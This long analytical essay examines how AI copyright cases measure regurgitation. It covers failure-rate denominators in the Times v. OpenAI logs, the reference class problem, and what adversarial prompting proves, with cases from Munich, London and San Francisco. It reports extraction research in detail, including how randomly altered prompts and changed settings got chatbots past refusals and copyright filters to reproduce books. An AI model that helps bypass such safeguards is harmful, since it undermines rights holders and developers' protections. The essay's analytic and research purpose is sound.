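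His adversarial prompts recovered an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 works, but the average would be the same if he had recovered 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. According to OpenAI, experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used 250 million prompts and extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, getting on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. OpenAI contrasts the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that plaintiffs' experts extracted in the Google Books case of 2015, which Google won. But the Times alone asserts just over six million articles, so a share close to 2.6% would mean more than 150,000 articles. How often ordinary users receive copied text has to be measured from the logs.

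### What the publishers say is missing from the logs

According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then agreed to 20 million, which they chose themselves from a list of metadata. A sample of 120 million with the same failure rate would have contained about 144 regurgitations and narrowed the interval to between 1.0 and 1.4 per million. But the publishers' main objections concern missing or altered conversations, which a larger sample doesn't correct for.

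In July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. They say that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations, which made them unsearchable, and deleted billions more, including conversations that users had removed or for which they had switched off saving. They also say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and denied having control over business customers' logs. If that is right, the sample represents only the consumer conversations that users let OpenAI keep.

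The publishers also complain that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had picked, because it had kept deleting logs after a court order to preserve them, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Elsewhere they put the total at over two million, or 10% of the sample, which seems somewhat higher than the sum of those two figures.

The substitutions alone are unlikely to hide a high failure rate. Suppose the sample lost two million conversations and all 24 regurgitations come from the 18 million originals that remained. For the true rate to be ten times OpenAI's figure, the lost conversations would have to contain 216 regurgitations, a rate about 80 times that of the rest. Random deletions would not produce such a difference.

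The complaint about live web retrieval is harder to dismiss. Since 2023, ChatGPT has been able to fetch web pages while answering, a feature OpenAI calls Browse. A model can copy from an article in its prompt without having memorized it. The publishers argue that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions left too few Browse conversations in the sample, though their share of the sample is confidential.

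Suppose 10% of real conversations use the live web but only 2% of sampled ones do, and that copying happens 10 times per million conversations that use the web and once per million that don't. The sample would show about 1.2 copies per million conversations, when the true figure is 1.9. A statistician who knew the real share could correct this by giving each sampled web conversation more weight, as long as the web conversations missing from the sample resembled those in it.

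OpenAI says that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer, and that over 96% of the copies the publishers allege were made through Browse involve only short snippets from a search engine. The two kinds of copying may also differ legally. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched web pages in answers probably isn't. A judge who agreed would have little use for a single rate covering both kinds of copying.

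Finally, the publishers object to redactions. OpenAI made them with an AI tool meant to protect users' privacy. The sample it first handed over, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, an average of 950 per conversation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say many remain, including redactions of their own names and web domains.

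Redactions could lower the numerator, because news articles are full of names and a search for word-for-word matches can miss a copied passage if some of its words are masked. Substituted conversations could raise or lower the rate, but masking can only lower it. If OpenAI's expert searched the masked text, the true count is probably above 24. To find out by how much, the parties could plant known article passages in some conversations, run the same redaction tool and search over them, and count how many the search finds.

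OpenAI rejects the publishers' account and told the court in August that they were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also argued that the publishers had built their sanctions motion on practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Microsoft opposes the motion too because it fears "significant spillover prejudice" against itself, as Whitford reports in *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* (2026).

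The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Doubts about the sample support the first request much better than the second, because missing logs don't show that regurgitation was common. US courts may presume that lost records were unfavorable if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side, but they do this as a penalty, and the real rate would still be unknown.

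### Logs from before the filter

OpenAI built a filter to stop ChatGPT from regurgitating protected text. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to hand over 88 million conversations from before it used the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs describe two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had compiled for an internal project on regurgitation. Adding the sample of 20 million conversations gives 108 million, the total in OpenAI's brief.

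OpenAI had resisted, calling these logs "non-representative" and incomplete. They don't represent ChatGPT's whole history, and they contain no conversations with live web retrieval, but they may still be the best record of what users received before the filter existed.

OpenAI's figures give no sign that these older logs contain much more copying than the sample. The brief mentions 68 alleged regurgitations across all 108 million conversations. If those include the 24 from the sample, at most 44 came from the older logs, or 0.5 per million, less than half the sample's rate. This is a rough inference, because the brief doesn't break the 68 down by source.

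The publishers have not yet asked for a ruling on how often ChatGPT copies their work. Their motion for summary judgment presses the claims about outputs only against Microsoft, because they think those claims can't be decided against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions, PPC Land reports. The Times mainly argues that the companies copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The publishers add that fair use is a defense, so the companies must prove that the market suffers no harm. If the judge agrees, gaps in the logs weaken OpenAI's case more than the publishers' case.

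In a related case before the same judge, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs asked on the same day for a ruling that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and copying them for training. This copying happens before any user types a prompt, so a low regurgitation rate can't show that it didn't occur. The rate could matter only to whether the copying was fair use.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running list of case developments with entries up to October 30, 2026, shows no decision on the sanctions motion.

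### Twenty-four out of what?

OpenAI calculated its rate of 0.00012% by dividing by all 20 million conversations, although in 2025 it had said that more than 99.99% of them were unrelated to the publishers' claims.

The two positions are compatible because a conversation about a pasta recipe, though not evidence of infringement, shows that people use ChatGPT for other things. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers had argued they needed the logs to test defenses such as fair use, and that Wang rejected the claim that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant.

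OpenAI took the 99.99% from an estimate by the publishers that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. This is how the same 24 cases look with each denominator:

| Denominator | Conversations | 24 regurgitations as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 20,000,000 | 0.00012% |
| The most that "more than 99.99% unrelated" allows | 2,000 | 1.2% |
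| The publishers' higher estimate of relevant conversations | 1,200 | 2% |
| The publishers' lower estimate | 200 | 12% |

The last three rows are illustrations, not findings. The publishers made their estimate before anyone had searched the sample, and the 2025 and 2026 filings may define "related" differently. Even within the 2025 filing, OpenAI describes the estimate both as the share of conversations that might support the claim of verbatim copying and as the share likely to match the publishers' request for anything related to their content. Under the first description, the denominator contains only suspected copies, so 12% would be the share of suspicions that proved correct rather than a failure rate.

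The total number of regurgitations doesn't depend on which conversations are considered relevant. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models every week. If each had one conversation a week and the sample's rate applied, ChatGPT would regurgitate about 1,200 passages a week, with an interval of roughly 800 to 1,800. This estimate still depends on the sample being sound. Harm to the publishers' market is easier to weigh using 1,200 short passages a week than a rate of 0.00012% or 12%.

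### Four meanings of "typical"

A failure rate over mixed traffic is a weighted average:

$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

where $w_g$ is the share of conversations of kind $g$ and $r_g$ is the failure rate among them. Two people can agree on every $r_g$ and still report very different rates, because they use different weights.

One option is to count all traffic as typical behaviour. This suits questions about total harm, but it can be badly misleading about how well a product treats a particular kind of user. If ChatGPT's traffic doubled because programmers joined, its regurgitation rate would halve, though nothing would have changed for anyone who uses it to read the news.

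Another candidate is **all requests of the relevant kind**. This excludes the recipes and the computer code, but someone has to decide which requests are relevant. Suppose that a million of the 20 million conversations concern news events, 20,000 mention one of the publishers and 500 ask for the text of an article, and that all 24 regurgitations are among the 500. The failure rate is 0.0024% for the first group, 0.12% for the second and 4.8% for the third, and a lawyer could call any of the three relevant.

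In its brief, OpenAI treats **an ordinary user's requests** as the standard, arguing that no ordinary user would conceive of its expert's adversarial techniques. It has also accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force regurgitation. Excluding deliberate attacks makes sense if the question is what people normally receive. But ordinary users also rephrase questions when they don't get what they want, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can raise the chance of a harmful answer enormously. A rate per conversation also may not describe the ordinary user, because heavy users count for more. If 99 people have one conversation each and one person has 901, that person accounts for about 90% of the conversations.

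The last candidate is **the requests of a vulnerable group**, such as children or people in a mental health crisis. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in crisis, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of those conversations and never in any others. The rate of dangerous advice is then one in a million across all conversations, but one in 1,000 for people in crisis, who are the ones it could hurt. This rate is the hardest to measure, because a company has to work out from the conversations who belongs to the group, and any mistakes change both the numerator and the denominator.

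### The reference class problem

Philosophers and legal scholars call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many groups of cases with different rates, and it isn't obvious which rate applies.

*Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his stomach. The sentencing judge found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. Since nobody knew how much he had carried on the earlier trips, the judge eventually relied on data about other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers at that airport and, because of his job, to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge.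 These classes would give very different estimates. The appeals court rejected the calculation and demanded evidence specific to Shonubi.

Allen and Pardo (2007) argue in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* that nothing in the world marks one reference class as the correct one, and that people pick classes according to their interests. Using the narrowest possible class doesn't help, because it contains only the disputed event, so its rate is either 0% or 100%. They conclude that a formula can't settle how much a piece of evidence is worth, and that courts do better to compare the explanations each side offers.

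Some philosophers blame the reference class problem on the idea that probabilities are just frequencies. *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the other main accounts of probability face it as well. Hájek proposes treating probabilities as conditional from the start. We can then give one probability of a car accident if the driver is 20 and another if the driver is 20 and sober, without needing an unconditional probability. Someone who has to act on a probability still has to decide which conditions to include.

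Part of the reference class problem can be avoided with language models. Allen and Pardo's narrowest class, the event itself, is useless for a bus accident because nobody can rerun the accident. But a tester who has the exact prompt, model version and settings can send the prompt 10,000 times and count the failures. The result is a probability in Hájek's conditional sense, and the parties have little reason to argue about its reference class. They have more to argue about when someone averages over many prompts, because the average depends on how much weight each prompt gets, and sampling from the model can't determine those weights. Logs can show what people asked, but the court would still have to decide whether all of those people are relevant or only some.

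### Does the legal claim pick the class?

A practical lawyer might argue that courts can use the legal claim to decide which conversations are relevant, without settling the philosophical question of what counts as typical. If the claim is about harm to the market for articles, the court should count only conversations that could replace reading an article, which excludes conversations about pasta recipes.

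OpenAI itself changes denominators when the claim changes. The publishers also accuse it of removing bylines and copyright notices during training, which they say hides the source of regurgitated text. For this claim, OpenAI divides by the 68 alleged regurgitations, and its expert finds that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. The 20 million conversations are of no use for this question, because only copied text can have a hidden source.

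The legal claim can also determine which period to count. Compensation is for past harm, so conversations from before the filter was introduced should be included. An order governing OpenAI's conduct next year should depend mostly on how the current models behave with the current filter.

But in the case of fair use, the parties disagree about the law itself, and so about which conversations count. OpenAI argues that copyright protects only an article's wording, so the law doesn't recognize a loss when users come for the facts. On that view, the relevant conversations are those in which users wanted the text of an article, which in the invented example above are the 500 with a failure rate of 4.8%. OpenAI's legal theory therefore doesn't support the denominator that suits it best, although OpenAI could still base its market argument on how few such users there are. The publishers say that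 ChatGPT replaces their journalism by answering the questions readers used to bring to them. On that view, all million news conversations matter, but word-for-word copying is the wrong thing to count, because a good summary replaces an article just as well. The choice of legal theory determines both the numerator and the denominator, so a rate that takes one from each theory is not the relevant rate under either.

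Even with an agreed theory, someone still has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a user who asks for "the main points, in the paper's own words" wanted the article. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) suggests that courts can manage this because they only have to choose between the classes the two sides propose, and can ask which one predicts better without being so narrow that chance dominates. This approach fits the ChatGPT logs quite well. Splitting 20 million conversations by what the user asked for would separate groups with very different failure rates, while splitting the 24 regurgitations by newspaper, month and topic would leave groups of one or two.

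Cheng's test works best when the goal is prediction. A court could not use it to decide whether to care more about the average user or about a small group at high risk, because both rates can be accurate. That choice depends on whom the law is meant to protect. Until a judge decides that, an expert can report the rate for each class the parties propose, who defined the class, and whether they did so before seeing the results.

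## What does an output obtained by adversarial prompting prove?

In adversarial prompting, a tester tries prompts until one produces the bad output. That output can be excellent evidence that something is possible, for instance that a model has stored the text of a novel or can give working instructions for making a poison. It is weak evidence of what users normally receive, unless they write similar prompts.

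An authentic output obtained by adversarial prompting proves that a model can produce such content only if the output doesn't merely repeat text from the prompt or from a web page the model has just fetched. If the output is meant to show that the model copied a passage, the passage also has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. If it contains dangerous instructions, someone has to check that they would work. Showing how often the model produces such outputs also requires knowing how many attempts failed and how many other people would send such prompts.

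### The "hacking" defence

The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft included near-verbatim excerpts of its articles that their chatbots had produced. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Newser's *OpenAI Claims NYT Paid Someone to Hack It* quotes the company's allegation that the Times paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it took tens of thousands of attempts to get the results in Exhibit J of the complaint. It also said the Times had exploited a bug, used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and fed in portions of the articles it wanted reproduced.

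The Times answered in March 2024 that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article was enough to draw out the memorized text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both sides could be right. OpenAI was mainly arguing about ordinary use, that people can't use ChatGPT to read Times articles at will, while the Times was arguing that the model contains its articles. If a prompt includes only the opening of an article and the model supplies the next ten paragraphs, those paragraphs didn't come from the prompt. The bug doesn't explain them either, because a bug can only release text that is already stored.

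The charge that the Times fed in its own articles is more serious if the prompts contained long extracts, since a user who already has most of an article has little need to get the rest from a chatbot. The terms of use matter least, because a ban on certain prompts doesn't show that nobody sends them.

Two years later, OpenAI was still trying to get the Times's prompts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order disclosure of the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J, and to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

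### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a copied article. The chance of at least one success in 30,000 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

A claimant who can make 30,000 attempts will almost certainly get an output to attach to the complaint. The exhibit would look the same if the model had produced the article on the first attempt.

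A court can tell these situations apart if it knows the number of tries. One success in 10 tries gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 0.25% to 45%, while one success in 30,000 gives about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. The intervals don't overlap, though the claimant has one copied article in both cases.

The total number of tries can still mislead on its own. If the 30,000 tries covered 10,000 articles, each article got only three, and a handful of successes might mean that the model reproduces a few articles easily. If all 30,000 targeted one article, that article was very hard to extract. A court therefore needs to know how many tries were made on each article, including the tries that failed.

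It also needs to know what happened when the tester sent the successful prompt again. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 differently worded prompts and one succeeds. Every wording may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, or this wording may work every time and the other 9,999 never. The search would look the same in both cases. Sending the successful prompt another 100 times would almost certainly settle the question, with about 100 successes if the wording is reliable and probably none if it succeeded by chance. A prompt that took 10,000 attempts to find may therefore work on every later attempt, which becomes important once somebody publishes it.

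### Measuring what a model has memorized

For a model with public weights, a researcher can directly calculate the chance that it will copy a passage, without running repeated trials. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took a stretch of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping stretches.

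Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, an exact match quickly becomes less likely as the passage gets longer. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. One quotation from *The Great Gatsby* reached 35% in an early Llama model, so a user who supplied its first half would need about three tries on average to get the second half word for word.

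A long enough match also rules out coincidence. Suppose a model hasn't memorized a passage but still gives each correct token a 50% chance, which is generous. It would produce all 50 tokens about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Even with the 250 million prompts that publishers' experts used in the Times litigation, the chance of producing the passage by luck would be less than one in four million. A five-token match would occur about once in 32 tries, so it wouldn't prove memorization.

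Most of the models hadn't memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words of the first chapter. An average over 200 books would hide such cases, which matters because copyright claims are about particular works.

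Cooper and colleagues present their threshold as a scientific test of whether the text is in the model. They suggest that the law may need a different one, because the practical risk may be small if it takes thousands of prompts to get a single copy. They also mention later work in which passages near the 0.1% threshold could often be recovered almost word for word in one try, using settings that remove the randomness. Text with a low probability under ordinary sampling may therefore still be easy to extract.

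### Extracting books from commercial chatbots

Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't see the probabilities and developers add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book.

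Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one got through, up to a limit of 10,000. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
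| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |

The shares count only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words. The longest passage, from Gemini, ran to 9,070 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue it. This makes it very hard to explain the long passages as skilful guessing.

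The researchers chose the settings for each model that extracted the most text, and they mostly report the best run, so the percentages are not typical results. For the eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank the models, since the settings differed.

The counts of altered prompts are less precise than they look. If each random alteration has the same chance of working, a first success on attempt 258 is consistent with any chance from about one in 10,000 to one in 70. In the study, GPT-4.1 almost always needed many more attempts than Claude, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, and that pattern is better evidence of a difference between the models than the result for one book.

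Saying that "no altered prompts" were needed doesn't mean that a casual user would get the book. The Gemini run took 171 requests for the model to continue the text. Earlier trials had triggered a filter against reciting copyrighted text, so the researchers changed the settings and the request to avoid it. This is less contrived than using thousands of scrambled instructions, but people don't ordinarily use a chatbot this way.

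A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. If a developer reports that its expert couldn't extract a work, that shows only that the expert's method didn't work. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but the researchers recovered more text from the books they tested when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

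Storage matters legally because a model that contains a book may itself count as a copy of it. On that theory, the developer has made the copy before any user types a prompt, and extracting the book with contrived prompts is a good way to reveal it. If the claim is that users read books through the chatbot instead of buying them, the same extraction shows only that they could do so. Courts have begun to address this difference, but they have asked different questions about the prompts.

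### Munich: were the prompts simple?

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), GEMA showed that ChatGPT could output complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to very simple prompts.

OpenAI argued that any lyrics its models reproduced would result from users' prompts, which it doesn't control, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. On November 11, 2025, the court held OpenAI responsible, not its users. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports the court's reasoning that OpenAI ran the models and trained them on the lyrics, and that the models largely determined the content of the answers because the prompts were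 simple.

According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court also accepted prompting as a way to find out whether a model contains a work. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court ruled that both the memorized lyrics inside the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law. GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. OpenAI has appealed the ruling.

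Simple prompts help show that OpenAI, and not the user, is responsible for an answer. But a prompt's simplicity shouldn't matter when deciding whether the lyrics are stored in the model, because even a complicated prompt can't extract lyrics that aren't there. If GEMA had needed 5,000 scrambled prompts, it would have had a weaker case that OpenAI was responsible for the answers, but about as strong a case that the model stored the lyrics.

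### London: do real users write such prompts?

The High Court in London examined prompts in much more detail in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a judgment of November 4, 2025. Some images made by Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, carried imitations of the watermarks that Getty puts on its photographs. For its trade mark claim, Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced at least one such image in the UK.

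Getty's team tested four kinds of prompt: captions copied from its website, captions reworded by ChatGPT, invented prompts in the style of the captions, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". Many of the prompts produced images with watermarks. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the tests valid as "a proof of existence", and both sides' experts agreed that the tests did not measure how often users saw watermarks. The parties also agreed that the images could help the trade mark claim only if the prompts represented real use, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that a mere possibility was "not enough".

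So the judge looked for evidence of what real users type. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stability's own services, only one matched a Getty caption for five words or more: "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. Users of Getty's own image generator entered at least 15 matching prompts per 10,000, but the judge accepted that they behaved differently from Stable Diffusion's users. She rejected the copied captions, the reworded captions and the imitations for lack of evidence that any real user of Stable Diffusion had entered such prompts.

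She accepted "vector art" because users had posted watermarked images made with that phrase. For "news photo", she relied on an image of Donald Trump behind bars someone had made with a version of Stable Diffusion outside the case, and on evidence that users like to add stock phrases to make images look realistic. Based on this evidence, user complaints and Stability's internal messages, she found it more likely than not that at least one UK user of each of the earlier versions at issue had seen a Getty watermark.

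The court didn't need a failure rate to make that finding. Stability had conceded that watermarks from the first versions were "non-trivial" worldwide, and even the small British share of its users made a very large number of images. With use that heavy, a low rate is enough for a claimant who needs only one instance. Stability chose not to argue that a few watermarks were too trivial to matter. If it had, the court would have needed an estimate of how common they were, and neither side had a good one.

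The judge was right to give very little weight to Stability's best test, which used 1,000 real prompts, with 4,000 image requests for each version tested, and produced no watermarks. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such prompts might still produce them. According to an article in evidence, Stability's official channels produced 2 million images a day, so thousands of those could have had watermarks.

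Getty lost on the two later versions, SD XL and v1.6. Its team made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks and got none. Further experiments yielded four watermarked images, but Getty didn't show that real users write the prompts that produced them. These tests helped Stability, because if well-chosen adversarial prompts almost never cause a failure, ordinary prompts probably don't either. Evidence that Stability had removed watermarked pictures from the training data also suggested that ordinary prompts would rarely produce watermarks.

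The judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark finding but let Getty appeal on a separate copyright claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. That appeal is about copyright infringement, so it does not challenge the judge's treatment of the prompts.

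### San Francisco: how much text came out?

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's expert used adversarial prompting and couldn't get any of the models to produce more than 50 tokens from the books. In 60% of her tests, the authors' expert got the model most prone to copying to produce 50 tokens.

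A 60% success rate is very high for this subject, but it didn't change the ruling. Judge Vince Chhabria decided that people couldn't use Llama to read the books, because 50 tokens is only a sentence or two. He found that producing such small portions "if manipulated into doing so" didn't threaten the market for the books. On June 25, 2025, he granted Meta summary judgment on the claim about training, while a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books continued.

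He weighed both the amount of text and the effort needed to get it, but relied mainly on the amount. He wrote that a model able to generate significant portions of the books would threaten their market, because people would read those outputs instead. The authors also offered almost no evidence for what he considered their best argument, that Llama would flood the market with competing books.

The ruling is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' extraction of a nearly complete Harry Potter book from a Llama model, because J. K. Rowling wasn't one of the thirteen authors and the models memorize some books far more than others. The judge stressed that the ruling covered only the authors before him. Even for their books, his finding depends on the quality of the experts' methods. The experience with GPT-4.1 suggests that a more persistent expert might have recovered more.

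### Simple prompts and common prompts

A simple prompt isn't necessarily a common one. Getty's captions were plain English that anyone could paste into a prompt box, but the judge excluded them for lack of evidence that users did so. Conversely, thousands of people may use a strange block of text that tricks a chatbot if someone posts it on a popular forum.

The simplicity of a prompt is easier to judge than real use, because a court can read the prompt. Evidence of real use is better when the question is what users received, but the claimant may need the defendant's logs to get it. Getty could point to users' public complaints, but someone who gets a newspaper article from a chatbot has no reason to complain.

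The three approaches could produce different results for Exhibit J. If the opening words of an article really were enough to obtain the text, a court following the Munich reasoning might consider the prompts simple and hold OpenAI responsible for the answers. A court following the London judgment would want evidence that readers paste the openings of articles into ChatGPT. A court following Judge Chhabria's approach would look at how much of each article the outputs reproduced and whether anyone would read them instead of the original.

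### Should foreseeable misuse count?

A middle position between counting every successful attack and counting none would hold a developer responsible for outputs that people obtain by misusing the model in ways the developer should have expected. Product liability law has a version of this idea. It suits chatbots too, because people don't use them only as instructed. In the Getty case, Stability pointed out that its documentation put realistic pictures of current events outside the model's intended scope. The judge saw no reason to think that this would stop users from "playing around" to see what the model could do.

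On this view, a developer should expect users to rephrase a refused question, put it inside a story or ask it several times. A user who sends 5,179 scrambled versions of an instruction to obtain one chapter of Harry Potter would be harder to foresee.

The obvious objection is that any attack becomes foreseeable once someone publishes it. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their method on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing it. The method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. Once notified, the developers could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. But if knowing about an attack is enough to make developers responsible for it, they will soon be responsible for every attack in the research literature, and a claimant could make its own attack foreseeable by publishing it before suing.

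Publication can also make the attack much easier. The researchers needed 258 attempts to find an instruction that worked on Claude for Harry Potter. A person who copies a published instruction may need only one attempt, if the instruction works reliably and the developer hasn't blocked it. An output that was extremely rare before publication could therefore become common within days.

A court can partly answer the objection by asking what the developer knew when the model produced the output. A paper from 2026 doesn't make an output from 2023 foreseeable. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's statement in February 2024 that it had committed to fixing the bug hurts its defense for later outputs, because it knew about the problem by then, but helps its defense for earlier ones.

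That still leaves every output produced after the attack was published. It would be better to require that the developer should have expected people to use the attack, not merely that it knew the attack existed. Few readers would spend $120 on an imperfect copy of Harry Potter when, as Cooper and colleagues put it, "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The argument is weaker for Gemini, where extracting most of the book cost $2.44. It may fail completely for dangerous instructions, because someone planning a poisoning may have no easier source and may be willing to make thousands of attempts, and a single success could be catastrophic. Use of the same attack can therefore be foreseeable for one kind of harm but not for another.

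A developer can foresee misuse without being able to prevent all of it. Ahmed and colleagues cite the view that perfect safeguards may be impossible and that the standard may have to be "reasonable best efforts". A developer that learns of an attack, searches its logs for it and blocks the versions it finds is in a much better position than one that does nothing for a year. The search would also show how many people had used the attack, though it would miss users who had disguised it well. If the logs contain only three attempts, all by researchers, the developer has a good argument that the attack isn't part of real use, but if there are 10,000 a week, it matters little that a paid expert found the attack first.

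## Can a failure rate prove what a model said to one person?

Suppose a man tells a court that a chatbot advised him to stop taking his blood thinner, that he stopped, and that he had a stroke a week later. He didn't save the conversation, and the company no longer has it. But his lawyer has an expert who has measured how often the chatbot gives this advice.

If the model gives the dangerous advice once in a million conversations, the man can't win his case with that figure, because taken alone it means the model almost certainly didn't give him that advice. Suppose instead that the expert sends the question, as the man remembers it, 10,000 times and gets the dangerous advice in 8,000 of the answers. That 80% rate is well above the 50% a civil claimant has to exceed, but many lawyers and philosophers think such a figure isn't enough to find against anyone without other evidence.

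Their reasons come from a group of puzzles called the proof paradox. They wrote about buses, prisoners and burglars, so everything below about how their theories apply to a chatbot's answers is inference.

### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

The blue bus puzzle is based on a real case that involved no percentages. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to turn right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Only the Rapid Transit company had a franchise to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable showed a bus leaving at 12:45 on a half-hour trip that included Main Street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the state's highest court ruled for the company, in an opinion by Justice Spalding. The bus could have been a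 private or chartered one. The "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favored the woman's claim, but the court required "actual belief" that it was true.

Later writers added the numbers. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus was blue. In the other, there is no witness, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but typically refuse to rely on the market share, although they would be wrong equally often with either.

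The gatecrasher puzzle, from a 1977 book by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, shows why people hesitate. In the version in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross, 2020), 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 300 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and they sue John, who appears in a photograph of the crowd. The chance that he didn't pay is 70%. But if that is enough to win against John, it is enough to win against every spectator, including the 300 who paid.

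The prisoner example involves a higher probability and higher stakes. In it, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one didn't take part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people still don't want to convict him on that basis.

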